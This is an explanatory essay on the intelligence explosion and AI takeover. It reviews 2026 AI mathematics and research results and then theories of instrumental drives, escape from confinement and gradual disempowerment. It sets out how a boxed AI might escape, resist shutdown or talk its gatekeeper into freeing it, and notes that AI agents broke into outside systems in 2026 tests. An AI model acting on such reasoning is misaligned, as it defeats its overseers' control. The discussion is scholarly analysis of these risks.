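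People had posed these problems, often long ago, and OpenAI had picked which ones to try. Choosing a question worth answering is also intellectual work, and Good's definition covers it, but a test that gives the model its questions cannot measure it. Once the model had its question, people contributed almost nothing to most of the proofs. The day before the release, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), both in MIT's mathematics department, wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models could already produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human intervention.

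### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are the complex numbers at which the function equals zero. Mathematicians have long understood one infinite family of these zeros. The hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly ½, so they lie on a single vertical line. Their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread, so hundreds of papers explore what would follow if the hypothesis were true.

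In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the known minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. In October, an AI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the real parts of the zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. Human experts managed to work through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

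On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces much of his letter in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge wanted to combine two different ideas that had worked together in a simplified "toy" setting, and he steered the work towards a situation in number theory that resembled the toy one. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His six-week timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so part of the background for Claude's work came from another company's AI.

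This way of working differed from OpenAI's single prompts. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who described months of repeated work with Claude under an expert's guidance. The division of credit is based on Alpöge's own account, and he works for the company that makes Claude. But few mathematicians would lightly give away credit for the most famous theorem in their field.

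The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certified that it is correct. These communities maintain the language and its main library of mathematics. Experts had already vetted the library's formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that its final theorem matched that statement exactly. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then verified the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an invalid proof.

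Nobody has read the whole proof. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading user of Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The number theorist Michael Rubinstein began a guide for human readers within a day. The version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. He wrote it with the help of three AI systems.

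The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and learn from, and that AI "proofs" have given people no insight. They have a point, since many mathematicians hoped for new ideas more than for confirmation of something they already believed. But their objection gives no reason to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true. It also leaves a role for people only as long as they explain proofs better than machines do, and Rubinstein's reliance on AI for his guide is an early sign that this may not last.

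It is harder to say how far the ability extends beyond mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Good's machine would have to surpass people at both. Forecasts are a poor guide here, because Terence Tao, one of the most eminent living mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

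### A disputed enzyme

In biology, it is harder to tell how much people contribute. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. A month later, nobody knew what the new system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. CNN reported that the team had shared that work with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic had suggested. Anthropic told The New York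 Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

If Anthropic is right on every point, the agents took less than a day to find something that specialists had also found. That speed is impressive, but the discovery was not beyond human reach. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the agents did the searching after people had told them roughly where to look. A Lean file cannot settle this sort of dispute, because it can show that a theorem is true but not who thought of it. Biology has no equivalent way to establish even that a claim is true.

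### Young mathematicians consider leaving

People might also stop inventing because they see no future in it. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, by the MIT researchers Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), is an anonymous survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 percent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. More than three quarters said the pace of AI had reduced their motivation, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), and 76.3 percent expected more difficulty getting an academic post, according to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*.

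Many of them use the tools anyway. Among those who use AI in their research, more than half said they didn't like doing so. Yet over 60 percent pay for subscriptions themselves, and about 17 percent of the whole sample spend 200 dollars a month on ChatGPT Pro. DeepTech attributes this mainly to fear of falling behind in publishing.

The sample was not random. The organisers had meant to survey only their own department, for a letter to its leaders, but the form spread, so worried people may have been more likely to fill it in. Some who said they might leave may also end up staying. But almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, and all before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the mood may well have worsened since. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, takes the survey as a sign that the field is dying. If he is right, people could lose the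 ability to contribute to mathematics sooner than they would from advances in machines alone, because too few would have trained for it.

### From theorems to better machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has warned about superintelligence for decades, saw the Riemann proof as a danger sign. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI. Developers can test whether a change improves a model, but this usually means training something, which is much slower and more expensive than checking a proof. An AI working on a proof can try an argument, see it fail and try another within minutes. Williams thinks the Riemann result may be an early sign of faster progress in AI, but adds that nobody knows.

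Google DeepMind looked for such a speed-up in its own work and found no significant one. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026), the company reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but its internal index of model capability had kept rising at a steady rate. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

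AI can write most of the code without speeding up the work much. Suppose every code change used to take the same effort, the 12 percent now made without human involvement take no time, and the rest take as long as before. The work as a whole would then go only about 14 percent faster. The true figure for coding should be higher, because AI surely saves time on many of the other changes too. But coding is only one part of AI research, and faster programmers still have to wait for experiments to finish.

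In an interview published some weeks later, on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, seemed to say something different. He called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International (2026) covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The situation may have changed in those weeks, but both statements could also have been true all along. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more research effort to keep up a steady rate of progress, and AI may be supplying that effort. AI would then be a major factor in the gains without speeding them up. The October report deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it gave figures and because a company has little to gain from announcing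 that its AI has not accelerated its work.

### Pretraining loss

The best evidence of an acceleration comes from OpenAI. Developers first pretrain a language model by having it predict the next token in enormous quantities of text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large sample of text. It would be about 0.69 for a model that gave every correct token a probability of ½, about 1.39 for one that gave each a probability of ¼, and zero for a perfect predictor.

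Perplexity is a more intuitive form of the same measure, calculated by raising *e* to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of about 4, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the history of this number for its base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, using its own code as the unseen text. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, used the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

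The usual "scaling laws" predict the opposite. Under these laws, each tenfold increase in computing power removes about the same *fraction* of the loss that can still be removed, so each drop is smaller than the last. If computing power grows at a steady exponential rate, the loss should therefore fall more and more slowly.

Something at OpenAI therefore changed, but the curve alone doesn't show what. The company may have used far more computing power, better training text or better methods, and either people or AI systems may have found those methods. In its post, OpenAI placed AI's big contribution in the future, writing that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it already had in mathematics. The data also cover only one company and one kind of text. A loss that falls seven times faster does not mean that research is going seven times faster,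 because a single good idea can produce a large drop.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were among the world's best, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number. This evidence makes it less likely that bigger computers explain most of the industry's recent progress.

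This matters for an intelligence explosion because AI researchers could supply better algorithms without waiting for new factories. But Kaplan did not say AI had produced the algorithms, and he called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips could slow the search for better algorithms even when the final training runs are fairly small.

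### Naam's question

In September 2026 the technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam put the sceptical case in the title of an essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* The question is reasonable because, if machines were already driving their own improvement, progress should be speeding up by more than the extra money and chips can explain.

In *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye* (2014), Naam argued against expecting an explosion because making a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard. If the difficulty grew with the square of the intelligence, for example, a machine twice as intelligent as the human team that built it could, in the same time the team took, build one 2.83 times as intelligent as the team. The next two machines would reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the series would never pass 4.

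The OpenAI data partly counter Naam's argument. METR estimates that the acceleration began months before his essay, but only OpenAI could see the records of it at the time. Arguments made in September from the lack of a visible speed-up therefore relied on incomplete data. Kaplan's account also counts against the idea that progress has come mostly from spending more on each training run.

The sceptics' argument about causes has held up better. Google DeepMind had the data to detect an effect of AI on its own progress but reported no significant one, and it attributed its one above-trend model to the ordinary inputs of computing power and investment. OpenAI's faster progress could be the early stage of an explosion, but it could also come from a few good ideas its staff had in early 2026. Ord's work on generation time is another reason for caution, since a few months of faster growth are weak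 evidence about the eventual shape of the curve. A better test, which no company has published, would compare how much progress a laboratory makes with and without AI labour, using the same number of chips.

### How far the phrase has come true

The evidence comes closest to Vinge's version of the idea, in which people can no longer contribute, when machines prove statements that somebody has already written down. For most of the October papers, people added nothing of substance after the prompt. Alpöge, an expert in the field, did contribute to the Riemann proof by seeing which two ideas might fit together, but even he could not keep up with the machine.

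Good meant that people would no longer *need* to invent, which is further off. Engineers at Google DeepMind still contribute to most changes to the code, and biologists still have to find out what the new enzymes do. OpenAI published the October results without releasing the model behind them, so mathematicians without access to it still have to do the inventing themselves. Constantin reported that OpenAI's mathematical advisers warned of "a two-tier system" in which the laboratories get ahead of everyone else.

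None of these results is evidence for the grim meaning, in which people lose control of their future. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows what Claude can do with a problem that a mathematician gave it. It doesn't show whether such a system would seek power or what it would do with it.

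## Why would a more intelligent machine end up in control?

A machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still follow orders. Anyone who expects it to end up in control must think either that it could take control and would have a reason to, or that people would hand over control voluntarily. Early writers said much more about the machine's abilities than about its reasons for taking control.

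### Turing's machines and Vinge's rabbits

In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing argued that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage people should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. The novel describes a country that destroyed its advanced machines after a scholar warned that they were evolving faster than people and would come to rule them. He thought people would become the machines' servants because they could no longer live without them, not because the machines would revolt.

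Turing's reasons all concern ability, and neither he nor Vinge explained why a machine would want control. Vinge's comparison of people with rabbits is more vivid, and he made the same comparison with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their survival in the wild now depends on what people do with their forests. People could bring this about just by wanting the land, without disliking chimpanzees.

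The comparison with chimpanzees makes it plausible that a large enough gap in intelligence outweighs strength, but it leaves out some advantages that people would have over a machine and chimpanzees never had over people. People would design the machine, choose what to teach it, test it before releasing it and own the power stations it needs to run.

People dominate chimpanzees because they cooperate in large numbers and pass on what they learn, not because they are individually clever. A person alone in a forest, with no tools or education, is not obviously a match for a chimpanzee. The comparison is therefore more worrying for many machines than for one. Copies of an AI system could work together, and they would start with most of what people have written down.

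### How large a lead would be enough?

Nick Bostrom made the capability claim more precise. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) suggested that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage, enough to shape the future as it preferred. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he called this a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate everyone else. The book lists several abilities that could produce one: improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, breaking into computers, inventing technology and making money. A machine might need only one of these at first, because it could use that one to acquire the others. For example, it could use money to buy computing power, which helps with research.

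The faster AI improves, the greater the advantage of being a few months ahead. Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead of the next. If AI ability doubles every two years, the leader's system is about 19 percent more capable than its rival's, which is hardly enough to take over the world. If ability doubles every three months, the leader's system is four times as capable. A decisive lead is therefore much more likely in an intelligence explosion, although it could also arise from slower progress if the rivals were far behind.

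Even a very large lead does not always bring control. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but its government never seriously tried to take over the world. Historians can argue about whether it could have done so.

### Is intelligence the same as power?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the discussion should start from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than from intelligence. People's bodies and brains have changed little since prehistory, yet technology has given modern people the power to alter the climate. AI is more of that technology, so a fair comparison would be between AI and people who have AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which the AI would be more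 intelligent than those people.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably become more capable indefinitely. But people would lose control only if capable systems gained power and then used it against human interests. Many who worry about superintelligence think nobody can prevent such systems from gaining power, so they try to give machines the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep machines from gaining dangerous power. They recommend ordinary engineering measures: giving each system access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a limit.

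The outside world also limits how fast machines improve. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, needed only hours to surpass every human chess player. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data, which improved the driving further. But that took more than two decades, because mistakes on the road can kill people. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, adds that a machine cannot remove such limits by improving its own design.

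Some abilities may also have a ceiling. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on the limits of prediction, argues that even a superintelligence would be limited in some areas, such as predicting how a human brain will behave. Narayanan and Kapoor expect trained people to be close to the ceiling already in two areas that matter for a takeover, forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than teams of skilled people at either.

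This is a good case against a sudden takeover by a machine that has only just become clever. It is a weaker case against a takeover by a machine that hospitals, banks and power companies have relied on for years, because that machine would already have access to the outside world. The machine would also not need to build factories if it could influence the people who run them, as in Good's example of a machine that recommends its own operators.

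Comparing the machine with people who have AI to help them also assumes that their AI is on their side. If they depend on a system they aren't sure they can trust, or on copies of it, they may have no reliable help against it. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using simpler, more reliable AI systems to oversee the more capable ones. That could work as long as the simpler systems can recognise what the others are doing.

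*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, accuses them of arguing that AI must be continuous with earlier technologies because its effects arrive gradually. The criticism is partly fair, since electricity also spread slowly but, unlike AI, could not make plans. Still, their argument that AI can be controlled rests mainly on the many ways to restrict a machine, and it could hold even if AI is unlike any earlier technology. They do not claim to see very far ahead, and in a note to the guide they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

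### Rival machines

If several companies and governments had superhuman machines of similar ability, each machine could watch the others, and one that tried to seize power would face opponents as clever as itself. Bostrom accepts that this complicates his argument. His predictions about unlimited expansion apply most clearly to a machine with no serious rivals. For a machine with equals, expansion may require too many resources, or others may already have taken what it would have taken. He writes that nobody fully understands how superintelligent machines would behave if they suspected that others existed.

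Competition among the powerful does not necessarily protect the weak, however. The European empires competed for centuries, yet in 1884 they met in Berlin to agree on rules for dividing up Africa. Machines might find such agreements easier to keep. Bostrom points out that an agent that can change its own goals and let others inspect them could make keeping its promises a goal, and so become a trustworthy partner. People would benefit from a balance of power among machines only if some of the powerful machines were working for them.

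### Omohundro's chess robot

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered a reason why a machine might seek control, which Turing and Vinge had not done. At a conference in Memphis in March 2008, he asked his audience to imagine a robot built only to play chess. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he predicted that unless its makers designed it very carefully, a sufficiently powerful robot of this kind would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

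Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. A robot whose goal is to play chess can't play if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it. More computers would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire them. If someone changed its goal to playing draughts, it would play less chess, so it also has a reason to protect its goal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later reduced the argument that such a machine would protect itself to a single sentence about chess. Omohundro says his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends, though adults in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

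Omohundro called these tendencies "basic AI drives", but nobody has to program them in, and they need not involve any feeling. They are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve its other goals. Bostrom's "instrumental convergence thesis" states the general idea that some instrumental goals would be useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

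Omohundro also argued that machines would come to pursue their goals consistently. A machine that could inspect itself would look for inconsistencies in its preferences and remove them, until it behaved like the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could travel in circles forever, paying for every journey and getting no closer to what it wants. Bostrom is more cautious, because removing every inconsistency takes effort, and an agent that never meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies has little reason to bother.

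### A machine that only calculates pi

Bostrom's standard example of a harmless goal is calculating the digits of pi. Suppose that a machine in a box has only one goal, to calculate as many digits as possible over the next ten years. Its single computer can calculate a trillion digits a year, so it would calculate 10 trillion if it stayed. If it got out, it could take control of a thousand similar computers and calculate 10,000 trillion. If its operators caught it trying to escape, they would switch it off at once and it would calculate no more.

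Let *p* be the machine's chance of getting out. Trying to escape yields an average of *p* × 10,000 trillion digits, which is more than 10 trillion whenever *p* is greater than one in a thousand. A plan with a 99 percent chance of failure would therefore still be worth trying, even though the machine does not resent its operators or long for freedom.

Small changes to the story can strengthen this reason or remove it:

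| Situation | Digits if it stays | Value of getting out, in digits | Chance of success that makes trying worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 10 trillion | 10,000 trillion | above 1 in 1,000 |
| The operators plan to switch it off after a year | 1 trillion | 10,000 trillion | above 1 in 10,000 |
| Only the first day's digits count, and getting out takes all day | about 2.7 billion | 0 | none |
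| The operators will lend it a thousand computers for ten years | 10,000 trillion | 10,000 trillion | none |
| It counts leaving without permission as a loss of 20,000 trillion digits | 10 trillion | minus 10,000 trillion | none |

The argument therefore works only if the machine's goal extends far enough into the future for an escape to help achieve it. In his analysis of the convergence thesis, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. If it stopped to gather resources or improve its mind, the milk would arrive later.

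A modest goal can still be unsafe, though. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again in case it had made a mistake, and then build better equipment to check the count. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if the machine gives up nothing it values by checking, it has no reason to stop. The argument therefore also depends on the machine giving up little by acting compared with what it could gain. When the operators lend it a thousand computers, it has 10,000 trillion digits to lose and nothing to gain. But Bostrom warns that a machine that cooperates for this reason would stop cooperating as soon as it expected to do better without people.

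Finally, the argument assumes that nobody has built deference to people into the machine. A large enough penalty for leaving keeps the machine in the box whatever its odds of success, but its designers have to define "leaving" correctly. Omohundro doubted that prohibitions would hold. He said that a machine given a revulsion against changing its own code might build another machine to do the forbidden work. Similarly, a machine penalized for leaving *without permission* has a strong reason to get permission from the gatekeeper.

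### The wish to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have both argued that fears of a takeover confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. People compete for status because they descend from social animals that left more offspring by winning such contests. Computers did not evolve this way, so engineers should not expect a machine to want power unless they build that desire into it. LeCun also points out that even among people, the most intelligent are rarely the ones who most want power.

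Bostrom agrees with much of this. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and he introduces it with a warning against expecting human passions in machines. Pinker and LeCun are right about the robots in films, which rebel out of pride or anger. But their point about evolution does not answer Omohundro's argument, because the machine calculating pi has a reason to escape even though it has no wish to dominate anyone.

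LeCun's better answer is that designers can build submission to people into a machine as a guardrail. This denies one of the assumptions in the pi example. It is unclear whether developers can do this reliably, particularly since AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests in 2026. If developers can, a machine could have any number of long-range goals and still remain under human control.

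### Gallow's random desires

Even if nobody builds in deference, the convergence thesis may be too strong. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what it would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is not going to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it. A machine could likewise find a thousand computers useful but not worth pursuing. Even a superintelligence that could get them easily might have to do something it would rather avoid, and if its desires could be anything at all, nobody can be sure what that would be.

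Gallow then tests the thesis mathematically. He imagines a perfectly rational machine, which he calls Sia, and picks her desires at random from all possible desires. In his model, a set of desires assigns a score to every way the world could turn out, and each score is independent of the others. Sia chooses the action with the highest expected score.

If she has only two options, such as escaping and staying, she is equally likely to prefer either. This is because every set of desires that favours escaping has an equally probable counterpart, with the high and low scores reversed, that favours staying.

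When there are more options or several decisions in a row, Gallow does find some biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. In many simple cases she is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them, as Bostrom predicted. And she tends to favour choices that leave her more options later. Suppose that she sees ten prizes, one a day, and must take exactly one. If she knows in advance what they are, the first is her favourite only one time in ten, so she usually turns it down.

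A preference for having more choices can work against both power and survival, even though it resembles a preference for them. In Gallow's example, Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Because roulette can lead to many more decisions, a Sia with random desires will usually play. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis has "grains of truth" but is "mostly false", and that it does not show that catastrophe is the default outcome.

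The calculation is sound, but it depends heavily on how Gallow picks the desires. Because the scores are random, Sia's rating of a world with a trillion digits of pi is unrelated to Sia's rating of a world with a trillion and one. Hardly any of these desires resemble a goal that a person would give a machine. People want machines to make money, cure diseases or win wars, and more resources usually help with goals like these. Bostrom's thesis concerns a wide range of goals, which could include most of the goals people care about and still be a tiny fraction of all possible ones.

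Gallow assumes that a machine's desires are random only for the sake of argument, and notes that training a machine for a task probably makes it more likely to want to do that task. This supports his opponents' case, because a machine that wants to complete difficult tasks has a use for resources. It also helps people who hope to train machines to defer to them. The dispute depends on what goals training produces, which, as Gallow says, nobody can find out by reasoning alone.

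### Handing over control

None of this matters if people give up control voluntarily. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how that might happen without any machine seeking power or suddenly becoming more capable.

Their argument begins with why economies and governments serve people. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. People also have influence because economies and governments need them. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has to keep many of them fairly content. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Even cruel regimes depended on people, which limited how badly they could treat them without collapsing.

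AI could remove that dependence. Suppose a company lets an AI system choose its suppliers and investments, while a rival insists that a manager approve each decision. If the AI decides faster and better, the rival loses customers and has to do the same or close. Competition also discourages confinement, because a system in a box cannot place orders or move money. People also have less reason to learn skills that machines will soon have, and the young mathematicians thinking of leaving their field are an early sign of this. Eventually, people would no longer have the knowledge they needed to take the decisions back.

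The process could look like success for a long time. In one simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. People might stay rich in absolute terms, through investments or government payments, while losing their say in what the economy produces. In a worse version, machines outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to buy necessities even as the economy booms. Governments funded by taxes on AI companies would have little reason to listen to citizens, and the companies could spend their profits on preserving this arrangement. Giving every AI system exactly the goals its designers intended would not prevent this, because each system could serve its owner while people as a whole lost influence.

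Narayanan and Kapoor agree that when a person must approve every decision, that person tends to approve them without real scrutiny, or else a less safe competitor wins. But they expect markets to punish companies that control their AI badly. Waymo was the most careful developer of self-driving cars and did best. Uber and Cruise took more risks, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit while Cruise lost its licence. Regulation has also ended many races to cut corners on safety, in industries from steamboats to meatpacking.

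These examples all involve accidents, which people notice and can blame on someone. Kulveit and colleagues worry instead about AI that works well. Regulators don't investigate a company because its software made better investments than its directors would have. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although the pressure to hand over decisions may be greatest there.

A more recent objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises the gradual scenarios for showing society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, with plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. Yet people act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail bring it down by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could likewise produce protests, new laws and political movements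 long before machines could run a country. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" because the expectation of superhuman machines would cause it, whether or not they ever arrived.

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise, and answer that they might fail because companies that profit from AI would use their money to influence public opinion and the state. That could happen, but they have not shown that it would happen in every country, and a few large countries that kept people in charge could change the outcome. Jedlička does not claim that conflict would leave people in control. A frightened public might demand a ban on the most powerful systems, but a government frightened of its rivals might give those systems control of its army.

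## Why might a box fail to hold a superintelligence?

People who think a box would fail to hold a superintelligence usually grant that it could be perfectly sealed except for the channel through which the AI gives its answers, and that channel is what worries them. The argument for confinement is that even a machine with a strong reason to seek control is harmless if it cannot affect anything outside its computer. Biologists already keep dangerous viruses in sealed laboratories, and an AI looks easier to confine because it has no body and its keepers can cut off its electricity.

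### Drexler's sealed laboratory

Vinge called confinement impractical in response to Drexler's proposal for superhuman devices. Drexler's 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*, is mainly about nanotechnology, which means building things atom by atom. The sealed box in its safety chapter holds something much simpler than an AI. Drexler expected engineers to develop "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He feared that a single self-copying machine of the wrong kind could cause a disaster if it escaped.

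He therefore imagined a laboratory the size of a thumb, with a diamond shell around a work space no wider than a human hair. Any attempt to open the laboratory would incinerate its contents. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a later account of the same idea, compares a centimetre of wall around such a tiny device to a wall kilometres thick around a person. Researchers would work on the contents through a computer, and the laboratory would "let out information, but not dangerous replicators". Other machines, able to make only approved products, would manufacture any design that passed a public safety review.

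This is a sensible way to handle replicators, because a replicator cannot control what researchers learn from it. An AI would write that information itself, so the one opening Drexler left on purpose would be the most dangerous part of the box. Drexler came close to making this objection himself. He thought that containing simple replicators would be "no great challenge" because they would have no intelligence, but that preventing theft would be harder because thieves are intelligent. The same difficulty would apply to a superintelligence, which would be an intelligent opponent inside the box.

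For AI, the same chapter relies less on containment than on people building systems of several different designs and using them to check one another, much as scientists criticise each other's work and courts restrain governments. Drexler also expected these systems to think a million times faster than people, which he found reassuring because they would "have more time for second thoughts". Vinge used the same figure to argue that such systems could not be confined.

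### A prisoner a million times faster

Vinge asked his readers to imagine being confined to their house, with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had "little doubt" that over what the prisoner would experience as years, they could come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally" set them free.

| Time for the masters | Time for the prisoner |
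|---|---|
| 1 second | 12 days |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | about 2,700 years |
| 3 weeks | about 57,000 years |

If a gatekeeper takes one minute to read a reply and another to type the next question, the boxed machine has almost four years to prepare its answer. It could draft thousands of answers and consider how the gatekeeper might react to each, while the gatekeeper would see only a fluent, immediate reply.

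Vinge's phrase "helpful advice" matters because advice can free a prisoner without anything that looks like an attack. In the Book of Genesis, Joseph is in an Egyptian prison when Pharaoh sends for him to interpret a dream. Joseph predicts seven years of plenty followed by seven of famine, and recommends putting a wise man in charge of storing grain. Pharaoh chooses Joseph, who goes from prison to governing Egypt. Joseph's advice was excellent, and better guards would have made no difference because he broke no rule. An AI could likewise give honest and valuable advice until its keepers saw the box as an obstacle to getting more. In *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of his essay, Vinge has the prisoner come up with "a way to escape" instead, which suggests a physical breakout.

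The thought experiment has a weakness in its timing, because the prisoner thinks quickly but the masters carry out the advice at their own speed. If that takes them a month, the prisoner waits about 82,000 years. Vinge thought that a merely fast mind would "probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time". He also wrote that a mind whose capacity never grew would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, which is only a day or two for the masters. By his figures, the prisoner has to get out within days or weeks. That is enough time for a persuasive conversation, but very little for winning the kind of trust Joseph won. A program might avoid the problem by pausing while it waited, which a human prisoner cannot do.

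The factor of a million is also partly the masters' choice because, as Chalmers points out, people who run a simulated mind can slow down its clock. At a thousand times human speed, the machine would have less than 17 hours to think for each minute that passes outside, and at human speed it would have one minute. But by slowing it down, the masters would give up much of what made the machine worth building, and it would still be just as clever.

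### Fast dogs and short letters

Vinge called a mind that only thinks faster than a human "weakly" superhuman. A "strongly" superhuman mind would also think better, though he admitted that it is hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like. To show the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. He clearly expected that it would not.

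The dog comparison makes strong superhumanity more frightening, because people may understand such a mind as poorly as dogs understand people. It also shows the limits of speed. Extra time helps only a mind that could eventually work out how to escape, so a dog would never talk its way out of a kennel, however fast it thought. Vinge's prisoner could find a way out because it has a human mind, and human prisoners sometimes talk their way out.

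A stronger objection is that the prisoner has plenty of time but hardly any information. A gatekeeper who types forty words a minute sends it about 21 words for every year it experiences. A chess player can improve just by thinking, because everything about the game follows from its rules. But a prisoner can't learn just by thinking whether the gatekeeper is lonely, ambitious or religious, and a thousand years of reflection on ten short messages would mostly produce guesses.

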